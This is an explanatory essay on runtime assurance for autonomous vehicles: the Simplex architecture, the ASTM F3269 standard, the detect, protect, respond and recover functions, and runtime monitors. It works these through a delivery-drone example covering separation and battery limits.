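# How runtime assurance for autonomous systems detects, protects, responds and recovers

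## Autonomous systems, runtime assurance and an example flight

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out without a person directing each step. Delivery drones, driverless cars and warehouse robots are examples. Runtime assurance is an architecture for keeping such a machine safe while it operates. Trusted components monitor an untrusted controller and override it when its commands would lead to harm. The untrusted controller is often a neural network, but it can also be a purchased autopilot whose source code only the vendor has seen, or a human pilot. The trusted components have four functions: detect, protect, respond and recover.

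In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of preliminary recommendations from NASA, Brat and Pai (2023) use "runtime monitoring" to mean observing a running system. They use "runtime assurance" when that monitoring is combined with a response it triggers, such as a recovery manoeuvre, a warning alarm or a shutdown.

### Why testing beforehand falls short

Testers try a machine in some situations and infer how it will behave in the many others they haven't tried. Suppose ten conditions matter to a drone (wind, payload, battery age, light, nearby traffic and so on) and each has ten levels worth telling apart. That gives ten billion combinations, not counting the order in which they occur.

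A statistical argument does not require testing every combination, but it can require an impractical number of test hours. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that developers in commercial aviation must deal with any failure more likely than "extremely improbable", which means about one in a billion flight hours. If a function fails at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, testers need enough failure-free hours to bring that chance down to 0.05, which gives T ≈ 3/λ. For λ = 10⁻⁹, that is about three billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years, and any change to the software would restart the count. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli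 (1993) concluded that classical statistical methods require exorbitant amounts of testing at this level. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate of bugs found during debugging, did not solve the problem either.

Learned components make assurance harder. Engineers can check conventional software against a written specification, but a neural network learns its behaviour from training data, and nobody can fully specify what it should do with every possible camera image. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that a strong benchmark score for one model does not establish that the whole vehicle stays within its operating limits, or fails safely when conditions drift away from the training data. As information passes from sensors through perception and planning to the motors, a warning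 that a detection is doubtful can be lost between any two stages. A correct answer can also be as bad as a wrong one for a moving vehicle if it arrives late. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, note that this may happen because deep-learning software and its accelerator chips are designed for good average speed rather than good worst-case speed.

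Mathematical proof is the obvious alternative to testing, and researchers have had some success in proving properties of neural controllers. But Hobbs and colleagues judge that these systems are often too complex for rigorous guarantees. With runtime assurance, developers prove properties of smaller components instead. If the safety argument doesn't depend on the primary controller's internals, it gets no harder as that controller grows, and the developer need not repeat it after every retraining.

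### The Simplex arrangement

The basic design is the Simplex architecture, which uses simple parts to control complex ones. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with sorting a list. Suppose engineers can verify BubbleSort, which is slow, but cannot verify a much faster program. They run the fast program inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange items but never add, delete or alter one. The wrapper then checks that the output is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the check fails, or a timer runs out first, BubbleSort sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

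Vehicles lack such a clean check, since nobody can say whether a given steering command is "correct". Sha's answer is that correctness is more than safety needs. A command of doubtful quality is safe to execute as long as the vehicle ends up in a state from which a simpler controller could still take over. In each control cycle, many times a second, the following happens:

1. The primary controller reads the sensors and proposes a command.
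2. The monitor takes the current state and the proposed command, and predicts the state one cycle ahead.
3. The monitor applies the switching condition: could the backup controller still keep the vehicle out of danger from that predicted state?
4. If so, the command goes through to the motors unchanged. If not, the system discards the command and the backup controller takes over.
5. The backup controller keeps control or, in later versions of the design, hands it back once the primary controller's commands are acceptable again.

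Some designs check only the vehicle's present state, not the proposed command, and use a wider margin. Either way, the switching condition has to trip while the backup can still prevent harm. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. The safe set contains only the states from which the backup can still prevent harm, so it is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet.

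The guarantee depends on a trusted backup and a monitor that samples often enough to leave the backup time to correct the problem, according to Slagel, White and colleagues (2024) in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*. They formalised the arrangement in a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and treated the primary controller as a black box. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple part. Nesti and colleagues used a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, to apply this requirement. They ran the neural network under Linux in one virtual machine and put the sensing, monitoring, backup control and actuation in another.

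### Where the design came from

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues (2021), in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*. But Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi had described Simplex three years earlier, with factories in mind, in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995). They describe a line manager who refused a proven process improvement because the last attempt to change the control code had brought the whole process down.

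The usual remedy, having several computers vote on each output, did not help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote the upgraded ones; if they upgrade the majority and the new code has a bug, the system fails. Simplex runs the new code while keeping a trusted controller ready to take over. In the 1995 demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless its base keeps moving. The rod stayed up even though audience members rewrote the control software while it ran, adding whatever bugs they liked. Seto and colleagues applied the architecture to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in making semiconductors.

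In 2001 Sha gave the design a more general justification. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's set of slides on Sha's article of the same name, sets out the model. Reliability over a time t is R = e^(−kCt/E), where C is the complexity of the software, E is the effort spent on developing it and k is a constant. If kCt = 1 and E = 10, a single program has a reliability of about 0.90. If the same effort is split among three teams whose programs vote, each program has a reliability of only 0.74, and the majority is right about 0.83 of the time, even on the generous assumption that the programs fail independently. A backup with a tenth of the complexity, built with a third of the effort, reaches 0.97. These figures illustrate the reasoning but are not measurements, because the exponential form is an assumption, chosen to fit a few plausible postulates about bugs and budgets. The reasoning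 explains why Simplex backs up a complex controller with a simple one instead of running several complex controllers in parallel.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal control software is new and elaborate, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had by then been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older laws can handle.

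In an example from military aviation, the primary controller was a human. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force had begun to install less than two years earlier, then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The monitor used the aircraft's path towards the terrain, so the manoeuvre did not depend on why the pilot had stopped flying.

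### The ASTM standard and NASA's recommendations

Aviation now has a standard form of the architecture, set out in ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). This is the second edition of a standard first issued in 2017. The committee wrote it mainly for drones, but it also allows for use on crewed aircraft, and a human can act as either the primary or the backup controller. The standard, the Simplex papers and NASA all use different terms.

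| Part | Simplex literature | ASTM | Brat and Pai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary controller | High-performance controller | Complex Function | Complex function |
| Monitor | Decision logic | Safety Monitor | Monitoring |
| Switching condition | Edge of the recovery region | Safety Monitor Trigger Threshold | no separate name |
| Switch | Decision logic | RTA Switch | Switching decision logic |
| Backup controller | High-assurance controller | Recovery Function | Alternative or backup function |
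| Check on incoming data | no separate part | Input Manager | Input assurance |

The Input Manager is the main addition to the original design. It screens data before the monitor or the backup uses them. For example, it rejects a compass heading outside 0 to 360 degrees. It also compares independent measurements against known models of how the vehicle behaves.

ASTM uses two nested limits. The outer limit, the Predefined Bounds, marks the edge of acceptable behaviour. The inner limit is the trigger threshold, and the Recovery Region between the two gives the backup room to act. If a flight crosses the threshold, the backup may bring the system back inside the threshold and return control, or it may hold the system in the Recovery Region indefinitely, which still counts as safe. If the system passes the Predefined Bounds, the assurance has failed.

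A further definition settles where the protection applies. Let each D stand for a set of operating points. Then

D(RTA) = (D(RF₁) ∪ D(RF₂) ∪ …) ∩ (D(M₁) ∪ D(M₂) ∪ …)

where D(RF₁), D(RF₂) and so on are the points at which each Recovery Function provably works, and D(M₁), D(M₂) and so on are the points at which each monitor provably detects misbehaviour. A drone whose only backup is to land at once has no coverage over a lake, however good its monitors are. Read literally, the formula is a little generous: it would admit a point where the one working monitor looks for excess speed and the one working backup deals with a low battery. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to revise the standard, put the condition more tightly and require at every point a monitor that can trigger a *suitable* recovery. Outside the covered region ASTM does not permit designers to rely on the system.

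Brat and Pai wrote their recommendations to inform the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, and checked them against the ASTM text. They want the assurance layer to be simpler than the system it monitors and as independent of it as possible, so that whatever disables the primary controller does not also disable the monitor or the backup. They also want it to be benign, meaning that it introduces no hazards of its own, such as a backup taking over without cause, which can endanger a safe flight.

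ASTM presents runtime assurance as a possible alternative to the usual design-time evidence for the complex function, and counts it a benefit that developers can use components for which such evidence does not exist. Brat and Pai, however, still expect the primary controller to meet its own assurance obligations. They argue that regulators have to judge the integrated aircraft, and that a sound primary controller protects against interactions the monitor's designers did not foresee. ASTM does warn designers against using the architecture to excuse a poor complex function, but Brat and Pai reply that the ordinary assurance process is needed to find out whether a function is poor. Their position seems safer, because a monitor covers only the hazards in its specification, and a primary controller that triggers the backup every few minutes relies on it far more often than its designers intended.

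### Fault, error, failure and attack

Runtime assurance needs precise meanings for "fault", "error" and "failure", which everyday speech uses loosely. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A fault is the cause of a problem, such as a cracked solder joint or a mistaken line of code. It may lie dormant for years before something activates it and it produces an error, which is a wrong value or condition inside the system. A failure occurs when the error spreads until the system no longer does what it should. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* describes this as a chain that continues, because the failure of one component is a fault in the larger system that contains it.

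In a drone, the cracked joint might be in the sensor that measures battery current. When the joint opens, the flight computer records too little drain and overestimates the remaining charge. This estimate is an error, but nothing has gone wrong with the flight yet. A monitor that compares the estimated charge with the battery's voltage might catch the discrepancy while the drone can still reach a landing pad.

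Avizienis and colleagues treat deliberate faults as one class within their general scheme, but in runtime assurance it is useful to separate failures from malicious inputs. Here, a malicious input is data or a command falsified by someone who wants the system to misbehave, while a failure involves no adversary. The two can look identical from inside the vehicle. For example, a position report that is wrong by 200 metres contains the same numbers whether a receiver has broken or someone nearby is transmitting a forged signal.

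Engineers can assume less about attacks than about accidental faults. Hardware breaks at rates they can estimate, and two well-separated sensors seldom break in the same way at the same moment. An adversary can choose the worst moment, falsify both sensors consistently, and keep each value just inside the monitor's threshold. For neural networks, Nesti and colleagues list distribution shift, where inputs differ from the training data, separately from adversarial attacks, where someone adds a disturbance too small for people to notice that makes the network confidently wrong. Sha and colleagues had already given different guarantees for faults and attacks in 1995. Their version with three computers tolerated any number of bugs in the complex control software, but it tolerated malicious action only when the attacker was confined to one of the three machines.

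### The example flight

The example from here on is a single flight by a delivery drone to a customer. The drone's primary controller, a learned planner, chooses the path and speed. Its backup controller is much simpler and can only hold position, fly straight to an alternate landing pad, or land at once. These prepared alternatives are called contingencies.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Distance to destination | 9 km |
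| Speed | 15 m/s |
| Flight time remaining | 600 s |
| Power draw | 600 W |
| Energy left in the battery | 130 Wh |
| Energy required at landing | 20 Wh |
| Distance to the alternate pad | 3 km |
| Speed of the other drone, head-on | 15 m/s |
| Required separation | 50 m |

The monitor checks two requirements throughout the flight. The drone must keep its separation from the other aircraft, and its plan must remain achievable, meaning that at least one way of continuing still ends in a landing with 20 Wh in the battery and no other limit broken. The monitor checks separation using position and speed data for both aircraft, and checks the plan using the battery estimate, the power draw and the distance to each pad. A failure or an attack can make any of these values wrong. Keeping separation can also make the plan harder to achieve, because a detour around the other drone uses energy that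 the landing may need.

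## The four functions and where the split comes from

Detect, protect, respond and recover each concern a different question about the drone's flight. The time scales below are rough figures for a small drone.

| Function | Question | Input | Output | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Is the vehicle breaking a requirement, or about to? | Sensor data, commands, the written requirement | A verdict | One control cycle for a closing gap, minutes for a slow drift |
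| Protect | Can this command go through without taking the vehicle out of the safe set? | Proposed command, current state, safe set | The same command, a corrected one or the backup's | One control cycle to a few seconds |
| Respond | What should the vehicle do now instead of its original plan? | The verdict, the equipment that still works, the available contingencies | A chosen contingency or new route | Seconds to minutes |
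| Recover | Can normal operation resume, and what needs repair first? | Evidence that the problem is over, condition of the vehicle | Restored functions, or a decision to keep restrictions | Seconds to hand back control, days or weeks for repairs |

Suppose the other drone comes into view 600 m ahead. The two aircraft close at 30 m/s, so they will be 50 m apart in about 18 seconds. In the first second or two, the monitor detects the problem by predicting that they will pass too close. Protection means blocking any planner command that would leave too little room to turn away. The drone responds by taking a detour, or by landing if no detour is safe. It recovers when it is back on its route with the planner in control.

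An aircraft can have one of these functions without the others. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) describes monitors based on aviation safety standards and on internal requirements from Volocopter, a maker of electric aircraft. In the test flight, the monitor sent its verdicts to the remote pilot's ground station and took no action itself. The paper suggests adding automatic contingencies next.

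### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework

The split comes from computer security. In February 2013 President Obama called for a voluntary framework to help organisations in finance, energy, health care and other critical sectors manage the risk of cyberattack. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency known as NIST, released version 1.0 a year later. It had five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. In version 2.0, NIST (2024) added a sixth, govern. In outline, the six are:

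- Govern: the organisation sets, communicates and monitors its strategy and policy for cybersecurity risk.
- Identify: it works out what its current risks are, including those to its equipment, data and suppliers.
- Protect: it uses safeguards, such as access control and staff training, that make attacks less likely or less damaging.
- Detect: it finds and analyses possible attacks.
- Respond: it acts on a detected incident and contains the effects.
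- Recover: it restores the assets and operations that the incident affected.

In runtime assurance, people carry out the govern and identify functions before the vehicle moves. They list the hazards, decide who may set the limits and choose figures such as the 50 m separation. The monitor receives these figures as fixed inputs. If the analysts missed a hazard, or chose 50 m when 100 m was needed for safety, none of the four runtime functions will correct the mistake.

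The remaining four functions also change when they move from an organisation to a machine. NIST is concerned with cyberattack, and it describes outcomes for an organisation to achieve without prescribing how. A vehicle can also come to harm with no attacker and no broken part. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin, 2026) notes that ISO 21448, one of the main road-vehicle standards, covers hazards that arise because a system performs too poorly for the situation, even though every component works as built. For example, a working camera may be unable to pick out a pedestrian in fog. A vehicle's detection function therefore has to look for danger as well as for faults and intruders.

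The largest difference is speed. When NIST wrote the 2012 edition of its guide to incident response, organisations usually finished responding and recovering within a day or two. In its replacement, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) write that recovery now often takes weeks or months. A vehicle under attack does not have that long. UC Santa Cruz (2024) gives the examples of an autonomous vehicle that runs over pedestrians before a remote operator can step in and a chemical reactor that explodes before an analyst understands what is happening. It recommends keeping the slow review by human analysts and adding prompt, online mitigation.

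### Other ways of dividing the work

ResiliNets, a research project on the resilience of computer networks, uses an inner loop of defend, detect, remediate and recover. An outer loop of diagnose and refine improves the system over the longer term. *A Tutorial on Resilience in Smart Grids* (Stocker and de Meer, 2022) applies the scheme to electricity supply. Remediation raises the level of service while the damage is still there, and recovery removes the cause and restores the original state. For instance, when routers fail, a network can reconnect its users through new routes while the routers are still broken. Stocker and de Meer therefore plot the level of service and the condition of the equipment on separate axes.

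Their example from the European grid shows the timing of the phases. The grid has to stay close to 50 hertz, and the frequency drops when a large generator fails. The spinning mass of the other generators slows the fall, traditionally for about the first five seconds. Fast reserves then reach half their output within 15 seconds and full output within 30. This is remediation, because these reserves are too small to restore the frequency fully. Slower reserves finish restoring it. The failed generator may still be out of action at that point, so the service can recover before the equipment does.

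*REMIND* (Rosenstatter, Strandberg and colleagues, 2020) sorts resilience techniques for cars into detection, mitigation, recovery and endurance, drawing on 12 earlier surveys and reviews. Mitigation keeps the car operational, possibly in a poorer state, and recovery returns it to its best state. Endurance covers the 10 to 15 years of a car's life, with methods such as secure logging and the analysis of past attacks. *REMIND* has no heading for protection and places runtime enforcement, in which a monitor also acts on the violations it finds, under mitigation.

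In the monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop, a system manages itself by collecting data, interpreting them, choosing an action and carrying it out. All four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge. *Set of ACR development guidelines* (Ali and Fransen, 2025), written for the Dutch research organisation TNO, uses the loop for subsystems that defend a larger system without direct human control. It places access control, encryption and redundancy outside the loop but notes that the loop depends on them. The loop has no step for recovery because a system would go through the same four steps to respond to a problem and to recover from it.

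Erik Hollnagel's list comes from resilience engineering, a field that studies how people and organisations keep complex systems working. *Learning From Lessons Learned* (Sillito and Pope, 2024) summarises the list as an organisation's need to respond to disturbances, monitor flexibly, anticipate disruptions and learn from experience.

The match between these schemes is approximate:

| Runtime function | NIST | ResiliNets | REMIND | Monitor-analyse-plan-execute | Hollnagel |
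|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Detect | Detect | Detection | Monitor, analyse | Monitor |
| Protect | Protect | Defend | Part of mitigation | Mostly outside the loop | Anticipate, in part |
| Respond | Respond | Remediate | Mitigation | Plan, execute | Respond |
| Recover | Recover | Recover | Recovery | Plan, execute | Respond, in part |
| No runtime equivalent | Govern, identify | Diagnose, refine | Endurance | Shared knowledge | Learn |

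Every scheme includes detection under some name, and the schemes differ most on protection. Some also separate understanding from detection. A report by Zenzic (2022) on a British programme for connected-vehicle cybersecurity describes methods to "protect, detect, understand and react". That order suits an engineering team, but a car may have to brake before any onboard system has identified the problem.

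### Why protection often follows detection in a vehicle

Nelson and colleagues treat govern, identify and protect as preparation, because an organisation installs its safeguards before an attack, and count only detect, respond and recover as incident response. However, NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Version 1.1* (2018) describes the functions as "not intended to form a serial path". Under version 2.0, an organisation should protect and detect continuously, and keep its response and recovery plans ready at all times.

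Protection tends to get in the way of a vehicle's job. A drone that always allowed for the worst case would keep hundreds of metres away from any aircraft that might turn towards it, and would make few deliveries. Simplex avoids this by restricting the primary controller only after a check has failed. The right restriction also depends on where the other aircraft is, which the drone has to sense first. In Rosenstatter and colleagues' account of reconfiguration, the system also detects an attack first, then changes its parameters to protect itself.

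But some protection has to work before detection, because detection takes time. *Exploring System Resiliency and Supporting Design Methods* (2020) presents a timeline, taken from Ferris, with a lag between when a threat arises and when the system detects it. Resistance may be effective during that lag. For example, the spinning mass in the power grid slows the fall in frequency without any measurement or decision, which gives the reserves time to start.

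For a road vehicle, low speed has a similar effect. Suppose a car takes one second to detect an obstacle and then brakes at 5 m/s². From 15 m/s, it travels 15 m before braking and 22.5 m while braking, for a total of 37.5 m. From 10 m/s, the total is 20 m. The lower speed therefore reduces the detection range the car needs by almost half.

*Grand Challenges in Resilience* (2019) divides resilience in autonomous systems into resilience by design and resilience by reaction. Protection falls under both, which may be why the schemes disagree about where to put it.

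### Where the boundaries blur

Emergency braking counts as a response under NIST's wording, because the car acts on something it has detected. In runtime assurance it makes more sense to call it protection. The car brakes because a collision is a second or two away, regardless of why the planner failed to slow down or whether the journey should continue. The F-16's automatic pull-up was protection in the same sense. The response begins once the car has slowed, with the choice between driving on, pulling over and staying put. Separating the two is useful because engineers can verify a braking rule against one requirement over a few seconds, whereas the best place to stop depends on traffic, road layout and what still works. The distinction disappears for very simple machines. If a drone's only contingency is to land at once, landing is both the protection and the whole response.

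Landing at the alternate pad is a response, because the drone gives up the delivery to keep meeting its safety requirements. It recovers if someone changes the battery and it completes the trip. Other authors would call the landing a recovery. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) defines recoverability as detecting that risk has reached a specified level and then reducing it within a set period, and a timely landing meets that definition. ASTM also calls the backup controller a Recovery Function, even if it can only land.

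*RobResilience* (2026), which tests a framework for robots under cyberattack in eight scenarios, gives a reason to keep the terms separate. The framework checks separately whether an attack has disabled a critical device and whether performance has become unacceptable. A robot can lose a critical device and still perform acceptably, but if it cannot restore the device, the framework halts it to prevent further damage. The halted robot has responded to the attack and may be safe, but it has not recovered.

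The answer also depends on which system is under discussion. If the operator sends a second drone with a replacement parcel, the delivery service recovers within the hour while the first drone waits a week for a new battery. *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems* (Gaiewski, Vecherin and colleagues, 2026) studies this at the level of a mission in which several drones must together cover an area. Letting the drones' waypoints overlap, so that the mission could withstand a disruption, made full coverage more likely than the most efficient plan did. A strategy centred on recovery, which adapted the mission as it went along, did better than both.

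A permanent speed limit is protection even if the vehicle never detects anything. Stocker and de Meer give a similar example of defence, a firewall, which is in place before any attack. A speed limit belongs to runtime assurance if a trusted component enforces it, for example by capping every speed command at 10 m/s. A limit inside the untrusted planner's code does not count, because the safety argument cannot rely on that code. If the trusted component lowers the limit only in fog, the protection depends on a detector and fails if the detector misses the fog.

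The functions will overlap somewhat however they are defined. *Cybersecurity in Vehicle-to-Grid (V2G) Systems* (2025) describes the NIST functions as "neither strictly sequential nor entirely independent". Rosenstatter and colleagues list redundancy under both detection and mitigation. They count resetting a component to its initial state as mitigation but restarting it as recovery, although the two can be nearly the same. An arguable label does little harm as long as some component performs each function. A missing function is more serious, such as when a drone can divert but has no rule for when the planner may take control again.

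### The objection from surprise

Resilience engineers have a more basic complaint about lists like this one. As Sillito and Pope describe their view, resilience lies in dealing with unexpected events that fall outside formal procedures. Everything in the list deals with disturbances that somebody foresaw, because a runtime monitor checks written requirements and the vehicle chooses among contingency plans prepared in advance.

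The techniques themselves provide good evidence for the complaint. In *Continuous Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems of Systems*, Vogel and Langendörfer (2025) reviewed established resilience frameworks and found that defences against specific risks, such as firewalls and intrusion detection, are static and start only after predefined triggers. They contrast this with graceful extensibility, resilience engineer David Woods's term for the ability to keep responding beyond the limits a system was built for. Rosenstatter and colleagues note that detectors based on the signatures of known attacks have trouble with new ones, and that exception handling works only for events that programmers anticipated. Nelson and colleagues concede that no organisation can have detailed procedures for every situation.

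A monitor can check for effects without knowing their causes, so a small set of requirements about outcomes can cover a very large set of causes. For example, the wrapping on the parcel might tear and catch the wind, a hazard nobody thought of. At 600 W the drone would have landed with 30 Wh in the battery. If the extra drag raises the draw to 700 W, it will land with about 13 Wh, which is below the required 20 Wh. The monitor detects that the destination is out of reach, and the drone can divert, even though the monitor's specification doesn't mention torn wrapping.

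The reply works only if the surprise affects something the monitor measures and one of the prepared contingencies is still usable. If a crowd has gathered on the alternate pad and no requirement mentions people on the ground, the monitor will not flag a landing there. The objection is therefore stronger against any particular set of requirements and contingencies than against the four functions themselves.

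Someone has to keep extending that set. Hollnagel's anticipating and learning describe this work, as does the outer loop in ResiliNets. Vogel and Langendörfer propose building some of it into the system, with one layer that adjusts and prioritises countermeasures in near real time and another that learns from the results and revises policy over the long term. Their proposal is conceptual, and the faster layer mainly coordinates existing countermeasures. A safety layer that rewrote its own rules in flight would no longer be simple enough to verify, so for vehicles it seems wiser to leave the learning to engineers between flights.

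Learning between flights is not automatic either. In a preliminary study of 13 incident reports from software companies, Sillito and Pope counted 50 lessons, of which 29 had a planned action attached, though they note that actions for some of the others may be recorded elsewhere. In one incident, the automation failed and staff struggled to restore the service by hand. The company concluded that automating operational tasks had eroded people's knowledge of how to do them. An operator who relies on runtime assurance to handle foreseen cases may face the same problem when an unforeseen one occurs.

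### Applying the functions to separation and plan achievability

No published framework appears to apply exactly these four functions to separation and plan achievability, but several come close. Giaretta and Loutfi (2024), in *Cybersecurity and Embodiment Integrity for Modern Robots*, relate NIST's functions to a robot's ability to complete its tasks and keep its body intact. They argue that a robot should know how much disruption it can tolerate, which they link to identify and protect, and how much it can mitigate. Disabling a wheeled robot's arm stops it from picking up a cube but doesn't make a collision more likely, whereas tampering with a walking robot's gyroscope threatens both its patrol and its balance. Their text lists recover as one of the four relevant functions, but their table pairs detect with respond, which shows how easily respond and recover are confused. *A Formal Resilience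 Framework for Cyber-Physical Embodied Systems under Device-Level Cyberattacks* (2026) formally defines nearly the same two propositions. In one of its examples, a robot loses a critical camera and reassigns that camera's role to one of five others.

*Formulating a Comprehensive Cybersecurity Framework for Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles* (Thompson, Patel and Akbas) comes closest to separating the four functions. It adapts NIST's five functions to drones and simulates a head-on encounter with a helicopter, in which an attack can slow the drone's reactions and raise the risk of collision. But most of its functions are tasks for people, such as filling in an incident form and reviewing the response afterwards. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) is the nearest match on plan achievability. It checks whether a simulated car can still complete its mission as well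 as whether it is driving safely, but it does not divide the work into the four functions.

The mapping below is therefore an analysis, not an established scheme. It applies the definitions at the start of this section to the delivery flight.

| Function | Separation | Plan achievability |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Predict whether the two drones will pass within 50 m of each other | Check whether any continuation still ends in a landing with 20 Wh left |
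| Protect | Block commands that would leave too little room to turn away | Block commands that would put every safe landing place out of reach |
| Respond | Take a detour, or land if no detour is safe | Divert to the alternate pad or land at once |
| Recover | Rejoin the route and return control to the planner | Resume the delivery after a battery change, or once a corrected estimate shows enough charge |

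The actions in both columns use the same battery. The drone has 10 Wh more than it needs to reach the customer, enough for a 60-second detour at 600 W, so the monitor has to recheck the plan before the drone rejoins its route.

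## Detection and the limits of monitors

The delivery drone's monitor can turn sensor readings into a verdict in three ways. It can check the readings against a written requirement, compare them with what a model of the drone predicts, or estimate whether a neural network's output is trustworthy. Vehicles often need a combination, because a check on the 50 m separation is unreliable if the position data are wrong, and that check alone won't detect the error.

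### Checking a written requirement

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on quantities that vary over time. Engineers can use it to express when a rule like "keep 50 m from other aircraft" applies and how close a drone has come to breaking it. The logic's smallest unit is a condition on the current state, written as a function that is zero or positive when the condition holds. For separation, the function is d − 50, where d is the distance in metres. Engineers join conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and with the operators "always", "eventually" and "until", each of which can carry a time interval. *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2026) uses the logic to describe a drone landing on a ship. At some point the drone must reach a spot 20 m behind the ship and stay within 2 m of it for five time steps.

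A formula in this logic also has a robustness value, a number that gives the margin by which a flight satisfies the requirement (if positive) or violates it (if negative). The monitor calculates it from the inside of the formula outwards:

- For a single condition, the value is the function itself, here d − 50.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
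- "Always" takes the smallest value in the time interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

Suppose the distance must always be at least 50 m. If the drone measures distances of 120, 80 and 62 m, the margins are 70, 30 and 12 m, and the requirement's robustness is the smallest of these, 12 m. A fourth reading of 45 m would lower the robustness to −5 m.

The value ignores the trend, so a steady 62 m gap scores the same as a 62 m gap that is closing fast. It also mixes units. If the drone has 12 m of separation and 10 Wh of energy to spare, "and" returns the smaller number, 10, which is meaningless because it comes from comparing metres with watt-hours. Dividing each margin by its own requirement gives 0.24 for separation and 0.5 for energy. This puts them on a common scale, but the designer still has to decide whether the same fraction is equally worrying for both.

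Time also limits what a monitor can conclude during a flight. It can report a violation of "always at least 50 m apart for the next minute" as soon as one occurs, but it can't confirm success until the minute is over. It can never report a violation of "the drone eventually lands", because no finite stretch of flight rules out a later landing, unless the property is given a deadline. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, explains that monitoring can guarantee only safety properties, which state that something bad does not happen.

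Rushby's example is an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines while flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. The aircraft had plenty of fuel, but the tanks feeding those engines were empty. Two computers managed the transfer of fuel between tanks, and the one judged healthier was supposed to send the commands. Both had known faults, and the selected computer could not put its commands on the data bus. The backup systems stayed off because the computers did not report that both had failed. A monitor of each computer's detailed requirements would have missed the problem because the requirements themselves were faulty. Rushby suggests a rule such as "the fuel pumps should activate at least once per hour", which a monitor can check without any information about the computers.

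### From a requirement to a running monitor

RTLola is a language for writing monitors, developed by researchers in Saarbrücken. A specification in it has input streams, which carry sensor data, output streams, which are calculations on those data, and triggers, which send a message when a condition becomes true. A minimal separation monitor for the drone would look like this:

```
input distance: Float32
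output margin := distance - 50.0
trigger margin < 0.0 "Separation lost"
```

Engineers specify what to check, and the RTLola software determines the order of the calculations and how much memory they need. It rejects inconsistent specifications, such as one in which a stream would use a value that may not have arrived yet. Engineers can test the monitor on recorded flights, then automatically translate it into a circuit for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with configurable wiring. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) did this for superARTIS, a large unmanned helicopter at DLR. Each of their three specifications needed at most 600 bytes of memory and about 2.1 watts. Because the monitor runs on its own chip, it and the flight software can't slow each other by competing for processor time.

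Copilot, a similar language used at NASA, produces monitors in the programming language C that always take the same time and memory. In *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification*, Goodloe describes a Copilot monitor that checks whether a planned manoeuvre will keep two aircraft safely apart, typically by five nautical miles. The monitor needs the planned manoeuvre from the flight software, the aircraft's own position from its sensors, and the other aircraft's position from a radio broadcast. Goodloe reports that obtaining such data is often a serious obstacle because the hardware may be closed or proprietary. Engineers sometimes have to add sensors or rewrite the specification around what they can observe. Copilot monitors read the data at intervals to avoid disturbing the system they watch, so they may miss a change between two readings.

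### Flight work at DLR and Volocopter

Baumeister and colleagues first tested their monitors by replaying data from past missions of the superARTIS helicopter on a computer identical to the one on board. In one mission the helicopter crossed its geofence (the boundary of the area it may fly in) twelve times, and the monitor detected every crossing. A replay can't show what happens when the aircraft reacts to a verdict, because the monitor can't influence a recorded flight. Schirmer reports that the geofence monitor later flew on the helicopter.

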